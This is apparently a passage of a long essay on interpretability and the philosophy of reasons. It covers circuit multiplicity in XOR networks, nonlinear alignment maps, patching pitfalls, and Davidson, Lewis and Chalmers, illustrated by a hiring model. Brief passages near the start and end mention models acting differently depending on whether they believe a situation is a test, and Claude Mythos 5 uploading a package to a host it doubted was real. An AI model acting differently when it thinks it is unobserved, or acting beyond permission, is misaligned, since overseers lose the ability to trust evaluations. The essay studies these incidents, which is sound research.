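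Those comparisons produced the firmest findings. A notice about permission changed what Opus 4.7 did, while ordinary signs that the situation was real did not clearly change what Mythos 5 did. Investigators were much less certain about what either model believed, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

The activation readings might have narrowed that uncertainty if the researchers could have suppressed Mythos 5's apparent doubts and measured the effect on its actions. But Henry cites a December 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought, and these incidents involved all three.

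## Can several different explanations pass the same tests?

Anthropic had full access to its own models but could not find a single root cause for the 2026 incidents. Those models are enormous, so similar methods might do better on a small system that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on the chip that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari video game system.

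### A chip with nothing hidden

Engineers had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped 3,510 of its transistors, which act as switches. Jonas and Kording used this map to simulate the chip exactly and record the state of every transistor at every moment. They had the simulated chip start three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour to explain.

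Researchers jammed each of a chip's transistors in the "on" position and checked whether three games still drew their first picture. Jamming had no effect for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, and stopped only one game for 186. Each transistor is part of some simple operation, such as adding binary digits, that has nothing to do with any particular game. A researcher who labeled some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors" would therefore be wrong about what they do, even though the experiment correctly showed that Donkey Kong needs them.

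Other methods also misled. Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Granger causality tests whether past activity in one part of a system helps predict activity in another. It correctly found that the chip's registers, which store numbers, influence the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall it missed the influence in the opposite direction. Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and its memory read-write signal. Those matches were real but revealed little about how the chip processes information.

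Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too readily from a chip to a brain, and a language model is different again. Investigators can run better experiments on a language model. Jonas and Kording thought that jamming transistors would have been more informative if they could have controlled exactly which operation the chip was performing. Patching comes close to this, because it compares two runs whose prompts may differ by a single line. But Jonas and Kording also say they could have searched for the chip's adding circuits if they had known it had any, and investigators of language models rarely know which parts to look for. The mistake about Donkey Kong carries over most directly, because investigators can similarly mislabel a state that Clara's success depends on.

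### Two ways to work a staircase light

A wrong label is one problem, but several labels may also fit equally well. Suppose a staircase light has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up. Logicians call this function XOR. Here are two ways to compute it:

- **Exclude both:** (at least one is up) AND NOT (both are up)
- **Either alone:** (only the top one is up) OR (only the bottom one is up)

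| Switches up | At least one | Both | Only top | Only bottom | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | no | no | no | no | off |
| Top | yes | no | yes | no | on |
| Bottom | yes | no | no | yes | on |
| Both | yes | yes | no | no | off |

The two methods always give the same result, so nobody could tell them apart by watching the light. But they use different intermediate steps, and an investigator who can look inside would presumably find out which steps are there.

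Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this expectation in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. The network was small enough to list every possible circuit, meaning a part of the network that connects inputs to output.

They first searched for circuits that could compute XOR perfectly without the rest of the network, and found 85. They then labelled each unit in a circuit with a logical operation, such as "at least one", that was consistent with its activity. Each circuit had about 536 consistent sets of labels on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

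They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for units that might hold its intermediate values. To test a candidate, they patched in its activity from another run and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = swaps where the network's output matches the algorithm's / all swaps

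Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms this way. Both scored perfectly, and their steps could be matched to units in 159 ways. So even a test that intervenes on the network's internals did not determine which algorithm the network used.

No network had exactly one circuit-based explanation, and the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five.

Rival explanations survive unusually easily with XOR, because only four combinations of inputs could contradict them. Networks that learned several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. A language model uses the same units for a vast number of tasks, which might rule out many more. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 working circuits in the final layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that their networks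 differ drastically from language models, but argue, reasonably it seems, that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

Some of the 85 circuits may also have little to do with how the whole network works. Even if a circuit can compute XOR on its own, the network might rely on another one. Méloux and colleagues therefore suggest stricter tests, which would require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out and show that they make no causal difference. They also recommend checking an explanation against several criteria. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one.

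### When the translation does the work

In larger networks, a single unit often doesn't correspond to one step of an algorithm. Researchers therefore translate an activation *h* into new coordinates, swap some of those, and translate the result back:

*h*′ = φ<sup>−1</sup>(swap(φ(*h*)))

The translation φ is called an alignment map. Most researchers use a linear one, which amounts to looking at the same activations from a different angle. But the definition of a match between an algorithm and a network doesn't require φ to be linear.

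Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart.
3. In every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
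4. The steps of the algorithm can fit the order of the layers.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions explain the problem. Since every input leaves a distinct activation, a complicated enough map can identify the input from the activation and run the algorithm itself. It can then select an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires, so the network appears to follow an algorithm that the map is running.

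The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one. They used Pythia, a family of small language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". Their algorithm checks the order of the names and picks the person who isn't doing the giving. Complex maps could align the algorithm even with the two smallest models, which never learned the task.

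The maps also achieved perfect scores on untrained models with random weights. These models can't have an algorithm for working out who gave what to whom, so the maps must have learned one.

This suggests running the same method on an untrained copy of the model as a control. If the method also finds the algorithm in the untrained copy, its success on the trained model is not evidence that training put the algorithm there. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, while an eight-layer map did so at every stage. They also mention controls from the older debate about probes, such as testing how much a map can memorise, or reporting its complexity along with its accuracy.

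None of these controls determines how complex a map should be. A linear map may miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form, while a powerful one may produce a match that isn't in the model, which is the dilemma in the paper's title. A good result from a simple method, such as Karvonen and Marks's removal of a single direction, therefore deserves more trust than an equally good result from a flexible one. A natural language autoencoder is about as flexible as a translation can be, because it consists of two language models, so the comparison with an untrained copy would be especially useful there. Passing that control would still not show that an explanation is the only one, since the XOR networks were fully trained and still had several explanations.

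### Interventions that create an influence

Even a linear intervention can mislead by working through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose, for example, that part of an activation consists of two numbers, *a* and *d*. The value of *a* is 2 when Clara's résumé has the rowing line and 0 when it doesn't, but no later layer uses *a*. The value of *d* is 0 in both cases, although later layers would favour Clara if *d* rose.

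The investigator tests a direction *u* that points equally along both numbers, and copies the component along *u* from the run with the line into the run without it:

- with the line: *h*<sub>1</sub> = (2, 0)
- without the line: *h*<sub>0</sub> = (0, 0)
- *u* = (1, 1) / √2
- *h*<sub>0</sub>′ = *h*<sub>0</sub> + (⟨*h*<sub>1</sub>, *u*⟩ − ⟨*h*<sub>0</sub>, *u*⟩) *u* = (1, 1)

The patch has raised *d* from 0 to 1, so Clara's chances improve. But *d* was 0 with or without the rowing line, so the line had no influence through either number. An investigator would naturally, but wrongly, conclude from the patch that this direction carries the line's influence. The risk of this mistake is greatest when a search picks whichever direction changes the output most, since it can find mixtures like this one.

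Méloux and colleagues recount a dispute about such dormant pathways. Makelov and colleagues had warned that these pathways could lead researchers to misrepresent a model's mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that people can still use the resulting explanations to predict and control the model. That is a good answer for an engineer who wants to change what a model does, but it doesn't help an employer who wants to know why Clara won, because a pathway that could have changed the decision may have played no part in it.

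An investigator can use this arithmetic to check a result. Copying the whole activation gives (2, 0), which has no effect on the decision, so an investigator should be suspicious when part of an activation has a larger effect than all of it. Copying *a* or *d* alone also has no effect. The combination (1, 1) never occurs in an ordinary run, so an investigator can also compare a patched activation with those the model normally produces. These checks are harder when an activation has thousands of numbers, and a real influence can also look suspicious if another part of the activation normally cancels it.

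### Two outlooks on understanding models

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team had been disappointed by progress, including its own. The post includes the statement Henry cites, that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". One obstacle the team named was self-repair, in which other parts of a network make up for a part that researchers have disabled, so interventions don't give clean results. Another was that sparse autoencoders and similar methods still make significant errors in reproducing activations.

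*A pragmatic vision for interpretability* describes a team's shift toward choosing a practical problem, starting with the simplest methods and measuring whether they work. Its main example is Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from awareness of being tested. The best steering direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it worked without a full account of what was happening inside the model. For projects that aim at understanding, the team proposes making predictions that could prove false, such as which minimal change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively. The team still considers ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several. In the Alignment Forum discussion, one reader objected that this kind of planning steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity.

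Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, is much more optimistic about the ambitious aim. Many researchers had stopped studying individual neurons because they seemed to have several unrelated functions. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts using the same ones. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that he and others had misread the evidence for superposition.

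A famous neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cats and cars. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. If he is right, researchers accepted one explanation of this neuron for years while another fitted the same observations.

Cammarata attributes the apparent mess in InceptionV1's last layer to problems with its architecture, made worse by weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, he found 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He thinks most of the remaining confusion in other models comes from neurons that start responding to related things as they learn. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain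 "iy".

A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and warns that these figures depend on the threshold for counting something as "one thing".

Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide some independent support for this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which covers what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" when a prompt concerns either of two unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper or who wrote the fourth Gospel. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

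Critics doubt how much follows from this. The same news report quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch.

The number of neurons involved is another concern. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that neurons are sparse, meaning that only a few contribute much on any token. In the model they tested, keeping only the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the parts they examined increased the prediction error by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai applied the same limit on error to 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many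 neurons per token as the smallest.

I think Cammarata could be right about neurons and Google DeepMind could also be right about behaviour. Every transistor in the Atari chip has a simple job, but a list of those jobs would not explain Donkey Kong. Readable neurons would reduce the need for complex alignment maps, which would remove one source of false matches. The rival explanations that Méloux and colleagues found would remain, because they were already about individual units.

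### Models built to be interpretable

Another approach is to limit the possible explanations during training. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes networks in which each neuron has only a few dozen connections instead of thousands. For simple behaviours, these networks contain small, understandable circuits that are sufficient for the task.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, went further with Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. They first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used an automatic system to label over a trillion tokens of training text with them. They then added a module that makes the model represent its final activation as a sum of concepts, just before it scores the possible next words. The score of each word is therefore an exact sum:

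score = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

This sum is part of how the model computes the word, so investigators don't have to fit a substitute model afterwards. They can read off how much each labelled concept contributed, and strengthen or weaken it directly. The model can also link an output to parts of the prompt and to similar training data. Because it was trained to fill in masked words, masking Clara's rowing line gives it the kind of input it was trained on, which avoids some of the side effects of deleting text.

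Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The penalty for including the concept module stayed small and did not grow across a thousandfold range of training computation, while measures of interpretability, such as how accurately the model predicted concepts, improved. These results are some evidence against Google DeepMind's 2025 view that such methods showed no sign of becoming efficient enough for the largest models, but Steerling-8B, with eight billion parameters, is far smaller than those models.

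The exact sum covers only the last step. If it showed that a concept such as "leadership" had favoured Clara's name, the investigator would still have to find out how the earlier layers got from her résumé to "leadership". The label could also be wrong, since training can guarantee that the contributions add up but not that people have named them correctly. The unlabelled concepts could include the one that mattered.

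### Which differences matter?

The staircase light is on because exactly one switch is up. Both methods of computing XOR and all 85 circuits support this explanation. Knowing which one is correct would help an engineer find where to make a repair, but it would not change the grounds. Similarly, an employer doesn't need to know whether the model stored Clara's apparent wealth in one neuron or a hundred, but someone who wants to remove the bias does.

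"Leadership" and "wealthy family" are rivals of a more important kind, because they name different considerations and would disagree about some applicants, such as the scout leader and the polo player. Even if they have agreed on every résumé so far, that is not a reason to treat them as equivalent. (Whether anything could settle a choice between two descriptions that agree in every possible case is a philosophical question.)

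A difference in method matters when it changes what the answer depends on. Claude Haiku could have reached 0.8 in the cosine problem by calculating or by working backwards from the user's hint. Only the second method makes the hint a ground, and changing the hint showed that the answer depended on it. Haiku could also have added 36 and 59 in two ways, by carrying a 1 or by combining a rough estimate with the last digit, but the answer would have depended on the same two numbers either way. Which way it used matters for judging Haiku's account of its method, but much less for explaining why it answered 95.

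An investigator who reports that Clara succeeded because of her wealth should list which other explanations the experiments ruled out, such as leadership, and which they did not. For example, if the wealthy applicants in the test résumés all came from the same part of the country, region could also explain the result.

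## Does a mechanism amount to a reason?

Suppose an investigator has ruled out leadership, region and every other rival explanation, and has shown that a state representing family wealth decided the choice between Clara and Martin. The employer may still ask whether the model chose Clara *because* she seemed wealthy, as a snobbish recruiter might. Philosophers disagree about what that "because" requires, even for people.

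### Having a reason and acting on it

A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. For example, a man who wants to please his mother, and believes that going to church would please her, may go to church only for the music. Donald Davidson drew this distinction in a 1963 paper, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

For Davidson, a reason consists of an attitude in favour of actions of a certain kind, such as a desire or a sense of duty, and a belief that this action is of that kind. He argued that someone acts *for* the reason only if this pair causes the action. Many philosophers then thought instead that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a familiar pattern, as when a driver near a turning raises his arm to signal. Davidson replied that the pattern shows only that the driver had a reason to raise his arm; he might have raised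 it to wave to a friend.

A reason also explains an action only under certain descriptions. Davidson imagines flipping a switch to turn on the light and unknowingly alerting a prowler. This is one action, but his reason explains why he flipped the switch, not why he alerted the prowler. Similarly, a model that recommends Clara also recommends the applicant from the wealthier family. If it treated the rowing line as evidence of leadership, "recommending the applicant from the wealthier family" would accurately describe its choice but not explain it.

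### Causes that work in the wrong way

Davidson later found that causation was not enough. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger. He knows that loosening his hold would achieve this, and the thought unnerves him so much that his hold loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement that they would justify, but he didn't let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

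The attitudes must therefore cause the action in the right way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, outlines two responses. The modest one leaves part of that task to empirical science. The more ambitious one requires the person's attitudes to keep guiding a simple movement while it happens, and a more complex action to go according to plan. The climber's case doesn't meet this requirement because his attitudes don't guide his hand as it slips.

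Both problems can arise with a model. Suppose a lender's prompt contains the rule "reject anyone whose debts exceed half their income". An applicant has debts of 60% of her income, and the model rejects her, as the rule requires. A probe confirms that the model represented the rule. At least three mechanisms could have produced the answer:

| Mechanism | Delete the rule | Keep the rule but cut her debts to 40% |
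|---|---|---|
| The model reacted to her postcode | Still rejects | Still rejects |
| The word "reject" in the rule made the model more likely to write "reject" | Accepts | Still rejects |
| The model compared her debts with the limit | Accepts | Accepts |

If the model reacted to her postcode, it resembles the man who went to church for the music. If it merely echoed the word "reject", it resembles the climber, because the rule caused the answer it requires but the model did not apply it. An investigator could tell echoing from applying by changing the applicant's debts or the limit, but not by only deleting the rule or patching the state that represents it.

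This example exposes a weakness in the working definition of grounds as considerations that the model represented and that affected its output. The echoed rule meets both conditions. To tell whether the model followed the rule, we need a stricter definition that also requires the output to depend on the consideration in the way its content would lead one to expect. Even this may not exclude every strange route from rule to answer. But an investigator only needs tests that exclude the strange routes the model could plausibly have taken, not the complete definition that Davidson despaired of.

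### Assigning beliefs and aims

Applying the stricter definition requires knowing a state's content. Philosophers have studied a similar problem by imagining an interpreter who starts with no knowledge of what someone believes, wants or means.

W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that everything the speaker does fits "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" equally well, because wherever there is one there is the other. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. He also held that meaning involves nothing beyond observable behaviour, so on his view even a complete record of a model's internals could not settle which interpretation of its outputs is right.

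Quine's rabbit example suggests that some questions about a model's concepts have no answer, but it doesn't suggest that the choice between "leadership" and "wealthy family" is one of them. His rival translations all fit whenever a rabbit appears, whereas "leadership" fits the scout leader and "wealthy family" fits the polo player.

Davidson's interpreter works out a speaker's beliefs and meanings together, starting from the sentences the speaker holds true. Since each depends on the other, the interpreter needs a principle of charity, which is to make the speaker as intelligible as possible by treating them as a rational agent with attitudes broadly like the interpreter's own. Charity can still leave more than one interpretation open. If a woman calls emeralds "blue", she may mean green by "blue", or she may mean blue and have a false belief about emeralds. Davidson thought either interpretation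 would work if the interpreter used it consistently, just as either Celsius or Fahrenheit works for measuring temperature.

The same choice could arise with a hiring model that writes "strong leader" about rowers and polo players but never about scout leaders. The model may use "leader" to mean something like "wealthy person", or it may mean what everyone else does and wrongly associate leadership with wealth. Davidson's interpreter relies on behaviour, so knowledge of the model's internals has no special authority in choosing between these interpretations. The employer has the same bias to correct in either case.

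Interpreters need to be careful when applying the principle of charity to models, because it favours explanations that make sense to the interpreter. An interpreter relying on charity alone would attribute the choice of Clara to her ten years' experience.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gave his imaginary interpreter much more information: every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his internal workings, his history, and how he would behave in other circumstances. Lewis wanted to know whether these facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means, and by what principles. He wasn't proposing a practical method.

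One of Lewis's six principles is a version of charity, which allows for the errors we would have made with Karl's evidence and training. Another is that Karl's beliefs and desires should provide good reasons for his behaviour. Lewis hoped to state this mathematically, with Karl choosing the action that has the highest expected utility. The other four principles mostly concern Karl's language.

A simplified calculation shows why the principles have to work together. Suppose the value that a recruiter's judgement of leadership adds to an applicant is:

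added value = probability that the applicant can lead × importance of leadership

A probability of 0.9 multiplied by an importance of 10 gives 9, but so does a probability of 0.3 multiplied by an importance of 30. The same choice could therefore come from a strong belief and a weak desire, or the reverse. Looking at other choices would help to distinguish these explanations, and an investigator applying the principle of charity would favour the probability that the evidence supports.

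Lewis comes closest to saying that full knowledge of a model's internals would settle its reasons. But his physical facts include the history of the person being interpreted, so a model's weights would not be enough without its training history. He also accepted some indeterminacy where no set of attitudes fits perfectly, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. He refused to believe that two very different sets could both fit perfectly, and if someone proved that they could, he would conclude that a principle was missing. This position, which he labelled "Credo", is more a commitment than an argument.

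It is also doubtful that Lewis's principles apply to a model. He took them from common sense about people, and thought it well confirmed that nearly every human being has a set of attitudes that roughly fits them. There is no comparable evidence for models. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, also admitted that he had stated the problem in an "unduly individualistic way", because it matters what others of the subject's kind are like. A model's kind could be other copies of the same model, other language models, or the people whose writing it learned from, and it isn't obvious which.

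Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent that has them is a useful way to predict its behaviour. He called this way of predicting the intentional stance. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that two interpretations could predict a system equally well, and that there need be no further fact about which was true. On this view, even full knowledge of a model's internals would not decide between two such interpretations. That knowledge could still matter if it helped to predict what the model would do in new situations, where one interpretation might predict better than the other.

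### A log of a model's thoughts

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, adapts Lewis's problem to AI. He argues that finding the concepts active in a model is not enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete statement could be something the model believes, wants, or is only supposing. Investigators therefore need to find its propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing that something is the case or wanting it to be.

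Chalmers proposes building a "thought logging" system that would list these attitudes as they occur. In his example, a chess program's log contains the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A log for the hiring model might read:

- Goal: recommend the better warehouse manager.
- Judgement (credence 0.7): Clara comes from a wealthy family.
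- Judgement (credence 0.6): people from wealthy families manage better.
- Action: recommend Clara.

The employer would learn much more from this than from the label "wealthy family" on an active feature, because that feature might be active when the model is judging that wealth should *not* count.

An extended version, "reason logging", would link each attitude to the earlier ones that played a substantial role in producing it. A substantial role is not enough to establish that a system acted for a reason, because the climber's desire also played a substantial role in what his hand did. A reason log would need tests like the ones for the lender's rule.

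Chalmers finds that current methods fall short of such a log in different ways:

- **Causal tracing** looks for the layers where a model stores a fact, by disrupting its activations and restoring them a few at a time. Researchers have used it to edit a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advises tourists to fly there. But given the words "Rome has a tower called", the edited model doesn't supply "the Eiffel Tower", so it hardly has a stable belief. The method also handles only one fact at a time.
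- **Probes** can detect whole propositions, such as whether there is a black piece on a particular square in the board game Othello. Changing the state that a probe reads also changes the moves a model makes. But researchers usually need a separate probe for each proposition and must already know when it is true, and it is unclear how they could train one for goals.
- **Sparse autoencoders** produce an open-ended list of features, but mostly of single concepts. Finding "Australia" and "hot" doesn't show that the model represents Australia as hot.
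- **Chains of thought** already consist of sentences, but they are often incomplete or unfaithful.

Natural language autoencoders, which appeared after Chalmers wrote, come closer to the format of a log because they produce sentences about what a model believes or intends. But investigators find those sentences the hardest to check.

Chalmers also considers whether such a log makes sense for AI. Some object that models have no minds, and he replies that researchers can define "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind. Others object that belief and desire are crude ideas from everyday psychology and may suit AI even less than they suit people. Chalmers accepts that researchers may need to replace them with more precise categories, but he expects any useful explanation to still include something like goals and models of the world.

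Another objection is that models are unreliable. If a model's answer depends on how a question is worded, the model may seem to have no belief about the matter. Chalmers suggests treating this as "in-between" belief, which people also have. That description fits Claude Mythos 5, whose answers about whether its targets were real changed with the question and the point in the transcript. A log that recorded a single credence for the whole incident would have been misleading.

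### Content that depends on history

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, warn that researchers use the word "feature" for both an internal state and what that state stands for. They call the first the vehicle and the second the content, and point out that what determines content in a model is still an open question.

Chalmers describes two principles that appear in many theories of content. According to one, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a state that is active when cats are present represents cats. According to the other, a state's content depends on how the system uses it. Probes provide evidence about information, and interventions provide evidence about use. Many philosophers now combine the principles, because information works poorly for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use often leaves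 several possible contents open.

Externalists argue that content also depends on things outside the system. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where a different substance looks and behaves just like water. Someone there could be the same as you on the inside, but their word "water" would refer to the other substance.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply externalism to AI. In their example, Lucie applies for a mortgage, and a neural network called SmartCredit gives her a score of 550, too low for the loan. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank offers her a diagram of the network's roughly 150,000 connections and lets her watch the calculation. Neither answers her question, because the same initial program could have learned to assess political affiliation if it had been trained on other data. Cappelen and Dever look for the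 answer in SmartCredit's causal history, which includes training on credit scores given by human assessors. They argue that existing externalist theories fit human beings too closely, and set out to adapt them to AI.

If externalists are right, a model's internals alone can't determine its grounds. Suppose the state labelled "wealthy family" also responds to a particular region, because most of the wealthy applicants in the training data came from there. When an applicant of modest means from that region wins, the state may have misrepresented her as wealthy or correctly represented where she lives. On an externalist view, which of these happened depends partly on what training shaped the state to track, and the weights don't record that. An outside evaluator with the weights but not the training data would lack some of the facts that determine what the state represents.

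Externalism makes less difference in practice than this might suggest. Two models with identical weights give the same output probabilities for the same prompt, so an investigator who has the weights doesn't need the model's history to predict its outputs. Chalmers adds that interpreters can include facts about the environment when they have them, and otherwise use descriptions that depend less on it, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". The investigator could similarly describe the state as responding to whatever rowing clubs, private schools and this region have in common. That would be enough to predict which applicants will benefit, but not to tell whether the model has made a mistake about them.

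### Concepts without a human equivalent

All these approaches assume that an interpreter can eventually put a state's content into words. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, ask what would happen if some of it had no equivalent in human thought. Let *M* be all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and *H* those that people can adequately match to their own concepts. The remainder is:

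*X* = *M* \ *H*

Pierucci and colleagues call the members of *X* "xeno-representations". One might be a single feature that responds to deceptive promises, music that avoids its expected ending, and legal exceptions that change how a rule applies. "Broken expectation" roughly describes all three, but the feature might track a more exact distinction that no human concept captures. An idea that is merely new to us, such as a mermaid, doesn't count because it combines familiar things and is easy to understand.

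Their mathematical argument is that there are more possible distinctions than descriptions. People can write only countably many finite descriptions, which means that in principle they could number them all 1, 2, 3 and so on. If a model had infinitely many possible internal states, there would be uncountably many ways to divide those states into two groups, so some divisions would have no description. A real network has a finite number of states, *N*, and therefore 2<sup>*N*</sup> possible divisions. Even ten units that are each either on or off have 1,024 states and about 1.8 × 10<sup>308</sup> divisions. In principle, someone could describe any of these divisions by listing the states in one group, but in a large network most of the lists would be too long to be useful.

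This shows only that such concepts are possible. Nearly all of these divisions are arbitrary, and no model would use them. Training on human writing should also lead a model to learn many human concepts. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge both points and treat the existence of xeno-representations as an empirical question. They argue that researchers have had little chance of finding any, because most methods start with a human concept and look for it in the model.

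They propose looking for internal structures that researchers can find repeatedly, that affect the model's behaviour when changed, and that are stable even though attempts to describe them remain weak or inconsistent. A structure could meet all three conditions simply because nobody has thought of the right description yet. If Cammarata is right, the neuron that seemed to respond to both cats and cars was detecting an ordinary V shape. Repeated failure to name a state is therefore only weak evidence that it has no name.

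If such a state did affect a hiring decision, investigators could locate it, measure its effect and remove it. They could also tell Martin which changes to his résumé would have won him the job. But they couldn't tell him what had counted against him, or judge whether it was fair to count it.

### If models have only causes

A sceptic can accept every experimental result and still deny that any of them reveals a reason. On this view, acting for a reason requires something that models lack, such as consciousness, understanding or free will. A state that responds to rowing clubs makes the word "Clara" more probable, as a weight tips a scale. The sceptic would say that talk of what the model "took" rowing to show is only a convenient way of describing arithmetic.

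Chalmers's generalized attitudes can help us avoid this dispute. A thermostat has no mind, but in a sense it represents the current temperature and has the goal of reaching another. Suppose a nearby lamp makes it register 70 degrees in a cold room, and it turns the heating off. "It registered 70 degrees" is a useful explanation because it helps the owner work out that the lamp should be moved. Knowing the grounds of a model's output can be useful in the same way, whether or not they are reasons in the full sense.

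A more radical sceptic would drop talk of representation and explain outputs by the algorithm alone. Chalmers accepts that such explanations will often predict better. He objects that people may find them too complicated to follow, that they miss general patterns, and that they don't explain *why* a system acted. The last objection won't persuade someone who thinks the only "why" is a causal one, but the other two don't depend on models having reasons. Dennett makes a similar point about general patterns in a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*. A Martian who traced people's movements through physics alone would be amazed that an Earthling could predict the outcome just by knowing what people believed and wanted.

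The most useful findings about Clara and Martin hold whether or not a mechanism amounts to a reason. If the choice depended on the rowing line, Martin has grounds for complaint even if the model has no reasons. The employer can still predict which other applicants will lose out, and an engineer can correct the bias. In the lending case, changing the applicant's debts shows whether the model applies the rule, and the lender can rely on that result without deciding whether the model understands debt.

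Claims about honesty require more than thin grounds. To say that a model lied implies that it believed something other than what it said, and a sceptic will deny that it believed anything. The sceptic can still accept that Mythos 5 stopped uploading its package by the original route when a tool's output stated that the host was real. Blame also seems to require more than thin grounds, as would any duty towards the model. Chalmers suggests that if future systems are conscious, logging their thoughts without consent might violate their privacy.
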